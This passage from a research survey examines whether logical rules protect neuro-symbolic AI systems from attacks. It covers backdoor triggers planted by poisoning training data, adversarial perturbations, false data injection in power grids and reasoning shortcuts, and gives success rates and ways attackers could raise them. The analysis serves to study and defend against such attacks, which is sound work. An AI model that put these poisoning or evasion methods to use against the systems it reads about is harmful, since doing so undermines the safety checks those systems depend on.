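An attacker who knows the rules can also try to satisfy them. In Sotgiu's second example, the attacker again gets the albatross classified as an ostrich, then keeps altering the picture until the rule violation falls below the rejection threshold and the system accepts it. This extra step would be unnecessary if the rules already allowed the false labels.

Sheatsley and colleagues found something similar with an attack they designed to change only the most influential feature at each step, which disturbs fewer relations. After ten steps, at most 10% of its records broke the rules, and the solver could repair almost all of those. For PGD, nearly 60% broke the rules. The 82% comes from one careless attack, so it is weak evidence of how well rules stop a careful one.

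The water tank shows what a careful attacker needs. Suppose the attacker adds a to the inflow reading, b to the outflow reading and c to the reported rise. The residual changes by c − a + b, so it stays exactly the same whenever

c = a − b

The attacker can choose any two of the numbers freely and calculate the third. In the table, a and c are both 7 and b is 0. But if the attacker can reach only the level sensor, a and b are 0 and c must stay within the tolerance, so the protection comes from the readings that the attacker cannot alter.

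Electric grids have the same weakness on a much larger scale. Operators estimate a grid's state by finding the one that best fits many meter readings, and they check for large residuals to detect bad measurements. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed in *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids* that an attacker who exploits the grid's configuration can introduce arbitrary errors into some of the estimated quantities without setting off these checks. The errors pass because the false readings essentially describe another state that the grid could have been in.

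Alternating-current grids obey non-linear equations, so forging a consistent set of readings takes more than simple addition, but it is still possible. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, used data and the general form of the equations to construct physically consistent false readings, and found that residual tests may fail to distinguish them from normal ones. They conclude that operators need defences besides consistency checks.

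Basciano and colleagues tested deliberate lies in aircraft records, where the attacker writes the whole record. When the attacker only inserted a false value, 74% of the lies passed. When the attacker could also adjust up to five other fields to cover for it, 93.6% passed. The relations did make lies harder to cover up. Covering up a lie that the program had caught took 2.69 further changes on average, compared with 1.38 for a neural network that used the same residuals. With up to five changes, the attacker could cover up every lie the neural network had caught, but only about three quarters of those the program had caught.

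Leaving fields blank worked even better for attackers. When a field is missing, the program skips every relation that uses it, and Basciano and colleagues prove that its verdict then depends only on the relations it can still check. This is sensible for honest gaps, since the program doesn't fill in missing numbers, but it also lets an attacker disable a rule by omitting a field the rule uses. By withholding up to two fields, attackers got 96.4% of their lies past the check. An optional alert for missing fields that similar aircraft normally report reduced this to 72.9%, even when attackers knew about the alert.

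A record is harder to forge convincingly if evidence outside it must also be forged to match. Basciano and colleagues therefore also compare records with photographs, which can show, for instance, how many engines an aircraft has. This comparison is still a weak check. It scored 0.692, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, at telling matching pairs of record and photograph from mismatched ones.

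## What can an attacker still achieve when the rules hold?

Corallo and colleagues' September 2026 study of backdoors also uses evidence that the attacker cannot alter. In three of its four tasks, fixed rules combine this evidence with a picture that the attacker controls. The answer always obeys the rules, and the researchers measured how often it was still the one the attacker wanted.

### How DeepProbLog computes an answer

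The programs they attacked are written in DeepProbLog, a language that combines neural networks with logic. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) explain it in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* with the example of adding two handwritten digits. For each picture, the network gives every digit a probability rather than choosing one, and the logic program adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that lead to a particular answer.

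Suppose the pictures show a 0 and a 1. For the first picture, the network gives a probability of 0.8 to "0" and 0.1 to "1". For the second, it gives 0.2 to "0" and 0.6 to "1". The sum can be 1 in two ways:

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50

The training data contains the pictures and their sums, but no labels for the individual digits. Training adjusts the network to make the right sums more probable.

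Corallo and colleagues used a simpler version with one picture x and one known digit c, which the program receives as a number. The probability of an answer y is then

P(y | x, c) = Σ p(z | x), summed over every digit z that the rules combine with c to give y

and the system releases the most probable answer. For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary networks with the same *encoder*, the part that turns a picture into internal numbers. In these plain networks, a trained final layer replaces the rules, so nothing prevents them from giving 13 as the product of two digits.

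### Four tasks and four backdoors

One task is to add a handwritten digit and a known digit, and another is to multiply them. In the third, the system must name the garment in a small picture, knowing that it goes with a second garment whose name is given. Two garments go together if they suit the same season and belong on different parts of the body. In the fourth, the system sees an artificial traffic scene from *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) and chooses whether to drive forward, stop, turn left or turn right. For this task, the encoder must determine whether each of 21 concepts is present, and there is no second source of information.

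The four backdoors use different triggers: a visible patch (BadNet), a slight warping of the picture (WaNet), a change to its frequency components (FTrojan) and an artificial reflection (ReFool). The researchers poisoned 10% of the training data and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. They measured the attack success rate only on pictures that the backdoored model classified correctly without the trigger. For targeted attacks, they also excluded pictures whose correct answer was already the target.

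Without any attack, the rules made little difference to accuracy. The rule-based and plain models scored 98.8% and 98.4% on addition, 98.8% and 98.5% on multiplication, 93.2% and 92.7% on clothes, and 84.8% and 85.2% on driving. Most of the backdoors barely changed these figures.

### The most that the rules allow

Suppose that the trigger makes the encoder read every picture as the same false digit z. The known digit c still varies from case to case, and the attacker gets the target answer y* only when z and c happen to produce it. The best false digit is the one that works for the largest share of known digits. This share is the *reachability* of the target:

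R(y*) = max over z of Pr[the rules combine z and c to give y*]

The probability is over the known digits in the test cases that count towards the success rate. An attack that always induces the same false concept has a success rate of at most R(y*). A defender can calculate this upper bound from the rules and the known digits alone, before training any model and without knowing what the trigger looks like.

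With multiplication, the ceiling on the attacker's success rate depends heavily on the target. Target 0 is always reachable, because a false digit of 0 makes the product 0. Four ordered pairs of digits give 24 (3 × 8, 4 × 6, 6 × 4 and 8 × 3), but each false digit works with only one known digit. A trigger that turns every picture into a 3 therefore yields 24 only when the known digit is 8, in about one case in ten. Target 13 is unreachable because no two digits have that product. The table compares these ceilings with the measured success rates of the visible patch.

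| Target product | Known digits that fit the best false digit | Reachability | Success against the rule-based model | Success against the plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all ten | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 24 | one | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.807 |
| 1 | one | 0.103 | 0.082 | 0.801 |
| 81 | one | 0.100 | 0.073 | 0.801 |
| 13 | none | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.599 |

The zero for target 13 didn't need an experiment, because no digit satisfies the condition under the sum. The program therefore gives 13 a probability of exactly zero for any picture and any encoder. This is functional immunity in the strict sense, with all possible pictures as the input set and "never answer 13" as the specification. The rate for 24 is low for a different reason. In training, a poisoned example with the known digit 3 fits only if the picture is an 8, and one with the known digit 8 fits only if the picture is a 3.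 The encoder doesn't see the known digit, so it cannot satisfy both.

Corallo and colleagues write that attacks with target 13 succeeded against the plain network at least 84% of the time, but their multiplication table gives a rate of 0.599 for the visible patch, with a standard deviation of 0.489. Three runs near 1 and two near 0 would produce almost exactly these numbers, so the backdoor probably worked fully in some runs and not at all in others. The 84% may come from the *addition* table, where 0.840 is the lowest rate for target 13 among the working attacks. The comparison still favours the rules, since 0.599 is far above zero, but by less than the text implies.

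### Addition, and an attack that failed on both models

Addition has no absorbing digit. For any false digit and target sum, at most one known digit produces that sum, so the ceiling on an attack's success rate is always about 10%. With targets of 0, 9 and 13, no attack succeeded more than 10.1% of the time against the rule-based model, while the three working attacks succeeded 84.0% to 99.9% of the time against the plain network.

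The fourth attack, FTrojan, failed against both kinds of model in both arithmetic tasks, so its failure is not evidence that the rules stopped it. With the same settings, it planted a backdoor in an ordinary digit classifier, although its success there varied widely between runs.

These failures also suggest that the published rates include pictures whose right answer was already the target, contrary to the study's own definition. FTrojan scored 0.190 on multiplication with target 0 against both models, and 19 of the 100 possible pairs of digits have the product 0. Its scores on the other targets are also close to the share of pairs that give the target anyway: 0.038 for product 24 (4 pairs) and about 0.10 for sum 9 (10 pairs). The ceilings in the table are unaffected in substance, but a rate of 0.1 for sum 9 could come from a perfect backdoor or from no backdoor.

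For addition with target 0, the attack succeeded in 96.6% of the cases in which the known digit was 0 and in none of the others. An attacker who can see the known digit can therefore wait for a 0 before using the trigger and succeed almost every time. The average success rate over all cases, about 10%, understates this risk.

### Looser rules leave more room

The clothing rules exclude fewer answers than the arithmetic rules do. A bag suits every season, and no other item in the collection goes on the same part of the body, so "bag" fits all ten possible known items except another bag. The visible patch made the rule-based model answer "bag" in 81.6% of cases, compared with 99.9% for the plain network.

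The ceiling on the attack's success rate is about 0.82, rather than the 0.9 that nine out of ten would suggest, because the ten items are not equally common as known items. Bags account for 1,691 of the 9,276 cases, or 18%, in the breakdown by known item. The attack succeeded in practically every case that the rules left open.

The unequal frequencies can also help the attacker. "T-shirt" fits only four of the ten items, so an attacker who assumed that all ten were equally common would expect a success rate of at most 0.4. But two of the four, trousers and bags, are especially common, which raises the true ceiling to about 0.6. The visible patch reached 0.588. Corallo and colleagues offer the equal-frequency calculation as an approximate upper limit for attackers who lack the real frequencies, but here it is far too low, and a defender who relied on it would underestimate the risk.

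In the driving task, all 21 concepts come from the picture that the attacker controls. A target's reachability is therefore 1 if the target is possible under the rules and 0 if it is not.

| Target action | Visible patch, plain network | Visible patch, rule-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.979 | 0.973 |
| Stop | 0.979 | 0.984 |
| No action | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| Forward and stop together | 0.997 | 0.000 |

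The rules prevent the contradictory command completely, and all four attacks failed to produce it. They give almost no protection against the other commands. The most dangerous of these is surely "forward" in a scene where the car should stop, which the rules allow. The attacker only has to make the encoder report a clear road. Reachability does not distinguish between the possible targets either. It is 1 for "forward" under every attack, yet the warping attack succeeded in only 58.5% of cases and the visible patch in 97.3%. The difference depends on how well each trigger controls the encoder, which the rules do not describe.

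The same dependence on the encoder appears without an attacker. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) artificially corrupted the concepts that a different rule-based system had recognised in these driving scenes. As the corruption increased, both the concepts and the chosen actions became less accurate.

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes how a symbol can take on the wrong meaning even when no one tampers with training. In a reasoning shortcut, for example, a driving system may learn to classify pedestrians as red lights and still stop for both. With a backdoor, an attacker deliberately gives a symbol the wrong meaning and chooses when this happens.

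### When any wrong answer will do

A targeted attack fails if the rules exclude its one target, but an untargeted attack has many more ways to succeed. For example, if the picture shows a 5 and the known digit is 8, the right sum is 13. If the encoder reads the 5 as a 7, the result is 15, which is wrong but follows correctly from 7 + 8.

To test this, the researchers gave each poisoned training picture the label that follows the correct one in the list of answers. They counted any wrong answer as a successful attack. The table gives the success rates for the three attacks that worked in arithmetic, with the plain network before the slash and the rule-based model after it.

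| Task | Visible patch | Warping | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.984 / 0.926 | 0.556 / 0.864 | 0.820 / 0.832 |
| Multiplication | 0.798 / 0.516 | 0.833 / 0.006 | 0.912 / 0.127 |
| Clothes | 0.997 / 0.783 | 0.983 / 0.738 | 0.976 / 0.763 |
| Driving | 0.946 / 0.957 | 0.441 / 0.429 | 0.832 / 0.815 |

Untargeted attacks succeeded in 83% to 93% of cases, whereas targeted ones had reached at most 10.1%. The warping attack succeeded more often against the rule-based model than against the plain one, though the plain network's rate varied a lot between runs. In driving, the two kinds of model were about equally vulnerable. Corallo and colleagues name multiplication as the only exception, but the clothing rules also reduced attack success by more than 20 percentage points, a modest benefit.

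The researchers attribute the multiplication result to the large number of possible answers, but some arithmetic suggests a narrower explanation. If the right sum is z + c, the poisoned label is (z + 1) + c, so an encoder can satisfy nearly all the poisoned labels by reading each digit as the next one up. The researchers' plots show exactly this shift in addition. If the right product is z × c, the poisoned label is z × c + 1, which is a multiple of c only when c is 1, so the rules contradict about nine in ten of the poisoned labels in multiplication. On this reading, the low rates are due more to the false labels in the experiment than to multiplication, and they do not establish that an attacker who picked possible products would do as badly.

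A small addition experiment supports the point about labels. In *The Effect of Adverserial Attacks on Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Langeveld (2025) planted a backdoor in DeepProbLog whose false sums fitted the rules, and it succeeded in 100% of cases. The exact rate deserves little weight because this is a bachelor's thesis with only a few runs per setting, but the result is unsurprising. Langeveld's attacker wanted a false digit, which the rules accept alongside any other digit, whether known or recognised. The targeted attacker in Corallo and colleagues' study instead wanted the same false sum every time.

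### Why correct reasoning passes errors on

A theorem about a related kind of model helps explain these results. In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2025) studied systems in which a network recognises attributes, such as the colour and shape of a road sign, and a second component calculates the most probable sign from them. They proved that an attack on the picture cannot change the probabilities of the signs by more than it changes the probabilities of the attributes. They measured both changes by *total variation distance*, the amount of probability that must move to turn one set of probabilities into the other.

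For example, if an attack moves 0.7 of the probability from "3" to "8", the probabilities of the final answers can change by at most 0.7, so the reasoning cannot amplify the error. The theorem gives only an upper limit, and the rules determine how much of the error reaches the answer. With a known digit of 4, the sum for "3" is 7 and the sum for "8" is 12, so the whole 0.7 moves from 7 to 12. If the question were whether the digit is odd, moving probability from "3" to "5" would change nothing, because both give the same answer. Adding a known number always gives different sums for different digits, which fits the high untargeted success rates.

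Chen and Zhao consider small perturbations of the input at the time of use, not backdoors. But the inequality covers any change in the attribute probabilities, however the attacker causes it, as long as the reasoning component stays the same.

They also propose a way to absorb some errors, which resembles an error-correcting code. A no-entry sign in their example is red and round and has a slash. If the network reports a blue, round sign with a slash, and no real sign looks like that, the system can treat the report as a damaged description of the nearest real sign. When any two classes differ in at least d attributes, this tolerates up to

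r = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋

false attributes, where the brackets mean rounding down. With d = 3, the attacker has to falsify at least two attributes instead of one. In Chen and Zhao's tests on several sets of images, the method withstood attacks better than existing models of this type, though their analysis also finds a trade-off with accuracy on ordinary inputs. It can do nothing for the arithmetic tasks. A single false digit already leads to another valid sum, so d is 1 and r is 0.

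### Testing the ceiling

Reachability is a ceiling on the success rate as long as the false concept does not depend on the known digit. The trigger does not have to induce the same false concept every time. If it turns some pictures into a 3 and others into an 8, without regard to the known digit, the success rate is a weighted average of the rates for 3 and 8, which cannot exceed the larger of the two.

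The measurements for product 24 are consistent with this. The attack succeeded in 13.7% of cases with the known digit 3, 33.1% with 4, 36.7% with 6 and 14.4% with 8. Success requires the false digits 8, 6, 4 and 3 respectively. The four rates add up to 97.9%. This is within the 100% limit that applies if the false digit does not depend on the known one, because the rates are then the probabilities of four different readings.

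The attacker also cannot get around the ceiling by making the encoder spread its probability over several digits. If the trigger gave a probability of 0.25 to each of the digits 3, 4, 6 and 8, and the known digit were 8, the products 24, 32, 48 and 64 would each have a probability of 0.25, so the target would only tie with three other answers.

An attacker who sees the known digit and can choose among several triggers could vary the false concept to suit that digit. Such an attacker could reach the target 24 for four of the ten known digits (3, 4, 6 and 8) instead of one. The next table shows the same calculation for other targets. The numbers are calculated from the rules, assuming that all ten known digits are equally common. Corallo and colleagues did not test such an attack.

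| Target | Reachable with one fixed false digit | Reachable if the false digit can follow the known digit |
|---|---|---|
| Sum 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Sum 9 | 1 in 10 | 10 in 10 |
| Sum 13 | 1 in 10 | 6 in 10 |
| Product 0 | 10 in 10 | 10 in 10 |
| Product 24 | 1 in 10 | 4 in 10 |
| Product 81 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Product 13 | none | none |

For sum 9, the protection disappears because every known digit has a partner that brings the sum to 9. Only the impossible product has a ceiling of zero in both columns. A defender who wants a limit that holds against more flexible attackers should therefore count the contexts in which *any* false concept reaches the target, rather than those in which the best single one does.

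### What happens inside the encoder

The rules did not stop the encoder from learning the trigger. When Corallo and colleagues plotted the encoder's internal representations, pictures with the trigger formed a separate cluster in the rule-based model, whether or not the attack succeeded. The cluster was already visible with only 1% of the training data poisoned, a lower share than in the plain network. The protection came entirely from the later step, in which the rules assigned zero probability to forbidden answers. If an engineer reused this encoder with other rules, the backdoor would remain, and an attacker might be able to reach a target that the original rules had blocked.

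The study also doesn't test stronger attackers. Its attacker could poison only the final answers, while someone with access to the labels for individual concepts could teach the encoder a false concept directly. Each task uses a single picture, so the results don't cover attacks that alter several pictures together.

Corallo and colleagues suggest adding trusted context to tasks that currently depend on a single image. In the driving task, for instance, a traffic light could send the car an authenticated radio message, and a rule could forbid driving forward while the message indicates red. An attacker could then no longer make the car run that light by altering the camera's input. But a false obstacle could still make the car stop on green, and the rules still couldn't account for a pedestrian the encoder didn't report.

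## Does training a network on rules make it harder to fool?

In Corallo and colleagues' experiments, the rules blocked some wrong answers, but the encoder still learned the trigger. Other researchers hope that applying rules during training will make the network itself harder to fool. Training adjusts a network to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how bad its answers are on the training examples. Designers can add a penalty for broken rules to this loss, or they can place a differentiable rule program after the network, so that training can use errors in the final answer to adjust the network that supplied the concepts.

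Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that a rule program such as DeepProbLog stays in place after training and gives forbidden answers zero probability. A penalty for breaking the rules is used only during training, so nothing checks the network's answers afterwards.

### Why a low average penalty proves little

Suppose that a network reports how confident it is that a picture shows a stop sign, that the sign is red and that it is an octagon. Two rules apply: a stop sign is red, and a stop sign is an octagon. *NeuroShield*, the framework for traffic signs mentioned earlier, starts from a penalty of this form for each rule:

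penalty = −log(p(octagon) / p(stop))  if p(octagon) < p(stop)

penalty = 0  otherwise

A network that is confident of "stop" must therefore be about as confident of "octagon" to avoid a penalty.

Suppose two networks are each tested on 1,000 pictures of stop signs. Network A has no penalty on 999 of them. On the last, it gives "stop" and "red" a confidence of 0.9 but "octagon" only 0.009, for a penalty of 4.6, which makes its average penalty 0.0046. Network B gives "stop" 0.9 and both "red" and "octagon" 0.891 on every picture, for an average penalty of 0.02. Network A has the lower average, but it breaks a rule badly on one picture, and an attacker will look for more pictures like that one.

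A wrong answer can also receive no penalty. If an attacker alters a stop sign so that the network confidently reports a round speed limit sign, both rules hold, because they apply only to signs that the network calls stop signs.

### Searching for violations during training

A designer can reduce the first problem by training on the worst violations instead of the average ones. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, use a loss of this form, where λ sets the balance between accuracy and obedience to the rule:

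λ × (prediction loss) + (1 − λ) × (largest penalty found for any allowed input)

They use PGD, the step-by-step attack described earlier, to search for the largest penalty, and then adjust the network to reduce it. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) describes the same cycle of finding violations and correcting them.

One experiment uses handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The rule is that changing each pixel by up to 0.3 must not move any of the network's outputs by more than 0.05. The researchers tried several ways of translating logic into penalties. One, DL2, measures how far a comparison is from being true, while fuzzy logic gives every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1.

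| Training | Correct on unaltered digits | Rule holds under random changes | Rule holds under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.30% | 85.64% | 0.49% |
| With DL2 penalty | 96.96% | 98.08% | 92.38% |
| With fuzzy-logic penalty | 86.27% | 99.15% | 92.18% |

The ordinary network looks fairly stable under random changes but almost always breaks the rule under attack. Training on violations makes it break the rule far less often, but lowers accuracy slightly with DL2 and a lot with fuzzy logic. The rule is about stability, so the last column does not measure how often the network was right.

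Flinkow and colleagues also trained a controller for a small gliding drone on four separate rules, such as "pitch down when far above the intended path". Every rule-trained version obeyed its rule on all the random samples, but under attack the versions obeyed it in 72% to 98% of cases. These percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests the test had only 64 cases, so small differences between versions mean little. The rule-trained versions also had an average error two to six times that of the ordinary version.

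PGD does not always find the worst violation, so a network can pass the search and still break the rule somewhere. Flinkow and colleagues therefore write that loss-based methods give almost no formal guarantees. They see their training as preparation for a formal proof, which can succeed only if the network has the property.

### Traffic signs with rules about shape and colour

In *NeuroShield*, the network has one output for the type of sign, covering 43 types from a German collection, and others for attributes such as shape, colour and kind of icon. Penalizing each attribute separately did little for robustness in early trials, so the final version multiplies the attribute confidences together, with weights, and compares the product with the confidence in the sign. A second penalty encourages the network to spread its confidence over all signs with the same attributes, such as all speed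 limits. Neither penalty trains the network to distinguish a limit of 30 from a limit of 80, so that distinction depends on ordinary training.

The experiments use two attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and PGD, both of which may change each pixel by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. FGSM changes all the pixels in a single step, in the direction that increases the network's error, and is usually weaker than PGD. In adversarial training, the network learns from images altered by one of these attacks.

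| Training | No attack | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.67% | 36.7% | 25.5% |
| Rules only | 97.90% | 38.30% | 19.90% |
| FGSM images | 96.5% | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| FGSM and clean images | 96.40% | 46.70% | 34.10% |
| FGSM and clean images, with rules | 98.20% | 63.10% | 42.68% |
| PGD images | 4.5% | 43.6% | 38.65% |
| PGD and clean images | 7.00% | 44.3% | 39.70% |
| PGD and clean images, with rules | 98.5% | 65.75% | 56.00% |

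Training on rules alone did not help. It raised accuracy under FGSM attacks by less than two percentage points and lowered it under PGD attacks by more than five. The network became harder to fool only when it also trained on attacked images.

The size of that improvement is hard to judge because the two PGD-trained networks without rules identify under 8% of the clean images but about 40% of the attacked ones. A well-designed attack should never make a network more accurate, since the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. *NeuroShield* suggests that strong adversarial signals distort how the network represents clean data, but a fault in the training or the measurement seems at least as likely. The 17-point gain over PGD training reported in the abstract is measured against this baseline.

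The comparison between the two networks trained on both FGSM and clean images is more reliable. In that comparison, the rules add 16.4 points under FGSM and 8.6 under PGD. Adversarial training without the rules had already added 10.0 points under FGSM and 8.6 under PGD, so the rules helped about as much as the attacked images did against PGD, the stronger attack.

Even this gain may not come from logic. The rule-based networks also learn which shape, colour and icon belong to each sign, and this extra information might help even without a rule linking them to the sign. A control network with the same attribute outputs, trained on ordinary attribute labels, would separate the two effects, but the experiments do not include one.

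The attacks are also fairly weak evidence of security. *NeuroShield* describes no attack adapted to the rules, such as one that changes the sign and all its attributes together, and does not give the number of PGD steps. The choice of attack matters a lot, since a rule-based network trained with FGSM at a much larger limit of 0.5 scored 74% under FGSM and 25% under PGD. Even in the best case in the table, PGD defeats the network on 44% of the signs.

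### Rule programs compared with plain networks

A differentiable rule program still applies its rules when the system is in use. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, tested such systems at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. They used Scallop, a language similar in purpose to DeepProbLog. To save time, Scallop considers only the k most likely ways of reaching each answer. For every task, they compared the Scallop system with a plain network that had the same image or sound encoder but learned the final step from examples.

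In the first task, the system adds up several handwritten digits, and in the second, it counts how many are 3s or 4s. In the third, it identifies everyday objects in the CIFAR-10 collection from 11 concepts, such as "has wings". In the fourth, it recognises leaves by shape, edge and texture, and in the fifth, it recognises single spoken words from their phonemes, the basic sounds of speech.

The attacker used PGD with full knowledge of the system, including its rules. For digits and objects, the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.03 over 100 steps. At this limit, it succeeded every time against the leaf models, so the researchers lowered the limit for leaves to 0.007 and used 200 steps. For speech, the limit was 0.001, also over 200 steps. They measured the damage as the share of the original accuracy that the attack removed. The table shows the plain network's result before the slash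 and the rule-based models' results after it, as a range across different values of k.

| Task | Accuracy | Share lost to attack | Share lost to natural corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3 digits | 97.5% / 97.8% | 18.1% / 6.6–6.7% | 48.3% / 35.2–35.3% |
| Add 5 digits | 28.3% / 96.3–96.8% | 99.1% / 10.4–11.3% | 58.4% / 47.6–47.9% |
| Count 3s and 4s among 5 digits | 97.5% / 98.1–98.5% | 31.4% / 7.1–9.0% | 27.8% / 13.4–14.5% |
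| Objects | 77.2% / 70.8–71.5% | 97.2% / 94.3–97.3% | 19.6% / 18.6–21.7% |
| Leaves | 86.3% / 80.9–85.0% | 60.0% / 67.9–78.6% | 30.2% / 27.5–30.2% |
| Spoken words | 86.2% / 84.8–87.7% | 66.4% / 81.0–86.9% | not reported |

The result for adding five digits is the most dramatic but the least informative, because the plain network never learned the task. Counting is a fairer comparison because both kinds of model were about equally accurate before the attack. The attack removed 31% of the plain network's accuracy but at most 9% of the rule-based models'. Richards and colleagues attribute the difference to the final step, which the plain network must learn and Scallop computes exactly. This fits Chen and Zhao's theorem, which guarantees that exact reasoning cannot amplify an error in the concepts but gives no such guarantee for a learned final step.

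Part of the rule-based model's advantage comes from needing fewer training examples. When the models trained on only 5% of the data for counting among three digits, the attack removed 26.7% of the plain network's accuracy and 9.5% of the rule-based model's. With 25% of the data, it removed 12.0% and 7.5%.

Under attack, both kinds of model classified almost no objects correctly. The researchers write that the plain network kept more accuracy, but they report 2.2% for it and 1.9% to 4.1% for the rule-based models. The choice of concepts helps to explain why the rules added so little protection. Richards and colleagues looked for the smallest set that distinguishes all ten kinds of object, so the set has no redundancy. A cat differs from a dog only by "has retractable claws", and a ship from a car only by "has wheels". In the terms of Chen and Zhao's error-correcting method, d is 1, so the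 rules cannot tolerate even one false concept.

The rule-based models were easier to attack than the plain ones on both leaf and speech data. The speech result can't be attributed to the rules alone, because the two kinds of model were also trained with different prediction losses. On leaf data, the rule-based models matched or slightly outperformed the plain network under 19 kinds of corruption, including noise and blur, but did clearly worse under attack.

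Richards and colleagues also define an attacker who poisons the training data, but they report no results for this attack. The backdoor experiments by Corallo and colleagues provide better evidence about poisoning. In those experiments, the protection depended on which answers the rules allowed.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

A network trained through a rule program is usually given only the final answers, because labelling every concept is expensive. This allows reasoning shortcuts, such as the swapped 3s and 5s described earlier. In one of Marconato and colleagues' examples, the task is to decide whether two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, differ. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 would still lead to the correct answer every time.

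| Digits in the pictures | Digits as the network reads them | Right answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | same | same |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | different | different |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | different | different |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | same | same |

The network gets every answer right even though it misidentifies every concept. The table contains all the possible cases, so more training data of this kind would not expose the mistake. If an engineer reuses the network in a program that adds the digits, the program will return 2 for 0 + 0.

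The consequences can be serious when the rules change. Marconato and colleagues imagine that an engineer takes the driving network that confuses pedestrians with red lights and installs it in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows it to cross red lights in an emergency. In an emergency, the ambulance could then drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

Richards and colleagues found a shortcut in a sixth task, Pathfinder, which asks whether a line connects two dots in a 32-by-32-pixel picture. The network estimates how likely each pixel is to contain a dot and how likely each pair of neighbouring pixels is to be connected, and a Scallop program looks for a path. When the researchers plotted these estimates, they found almost the same small circuit for every picture, unrelated to the lines drawn. The network controlled the program's answer by switching a single dot on or off.

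This was not visible in the accuracy figures, which were 72.6% for the plain network and 72.7% and 73.4% for the two rule-based models. But an attack of only 10 steps removed 71% of the plain network's accuracy and 97% to 99% of the rule-based models'. Richards and colleagues connect this weakness to the shortcut, which is plausible because the attacker only has to control one dot. A single task cannot establish the connection, however, and the leaf and speech models were also easier to attack than plain networks, although the researchers report no shortcuts there.

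### Remedies for shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts as well as the answers. In the worst case, this requires labels for every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can learn the labelled combinations and still misidentify the rest. The network in *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) needs only a handful of labelled examples and learns to classify each new input by its similarity to them. According to Marconato and colleagues, this can rule out as many shortcuts as full labelling if the network's internal representations of each concept form a separate cluster.

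Better-chosen training cases can also help. Suppose a network learns to read digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can get both sums right by misreading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. If the designer adds 5 + 5 = 10, the network must read 5 correctly, and the first sum then determines 4. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 determines 3, and therefore 2.

Another option is to train the network on a second task that uses the same concepts. Marconato and colleagues propose asking for the product as well as the sum in the two original examples, and mistakenly claim that only the correct reading then fits. A network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 still gets both sums and both products right, because neither operation depends on the order of the digits. Also asking whether the first digit is larger than the second would rule out the swap.

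Designers can sometimes add a rule instead. Marconato and colleagues suggest a rule that a red light and a green light never appear together, which makes it harder for a network to confuse red lights with pedestrians, as long as the training scenes include pedestrians at green lights. This doesn't work for addition because its rules are already complete. Designers can also make the network reconstruct the picture from its concepts. This discourages it from merging two digits into one symbol, but it doesn't prevent a swap, since the network can learn to draw a 0 whenever the symbol is "1".

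Some checks for shortcuts work without concept labels. The tool countrss estimates, before any training, how many shortcuts a set of rules and training cases allows. A designer can also train several networks and compare their concepts. If the networks give the same answers but different concepts, at least one has learned a shortcut. Matching concepts do not rule out a shortcut, because all the networks may have learned the same one.

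These remedies have worked mainly on small problems. Marconato and colleagues list four that researchers have tried on a driving benchmark with real dashcam images, including concept labels and labelled examples, and none prevented every shortcut. An attacker can also make a network misidentify a concept it has learned correctly. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's network, for instance, recognises a concept by how close the picture is to labelled examples in the network's internal representation, and an attacker can change that distance by altering the picture.

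## What if text or a scene is wrongly translated into logic?

A network that recognises digits chooses among ten concepts fixed in advance, but there is no such list for a refund policy or a cluttered room, so a language or vision model has to write the logic itself. Usually the model translates the text into *first-order logic*, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. A solver then tests whether a conclusion follows from the translated premises. The system answers "true" if the solver proves the conclusion, "false" if it proves the opposite, and "uncertain" if it can prove neither.

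The solver guarantees only that the answer follows from the formulas. If the formulas don't match the text, the answer can be wrong, just as a Sudoku solution can be wrong if a clue was misread.

### A rule written backwards

Suppose a shop's policy says "no refund unless the item is unopened". A customer needs an unopened item to get a refund, but other conditions may apply too. With an arrow for "if ... then", the correct translation is:

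Refund(x) → Unopened(x)

A model that reverses the implication writes:

Unopened(x) → Refund(x)

A customer now returns an unopened kettle bought in a clearance sale, and the shop gives no refunds on clearance items. From the reversed rule and the fact Unopened(kettle), the solver produces a valid one-step proof of Refund(kettle), even though the customer is not entitled to a refund.

| Item | Result with the correct rule | Result with the reversed rule |
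|---|---|---|
| Unopened | uncertain | refund proved |
| Opened | no refund proved | uncertain |

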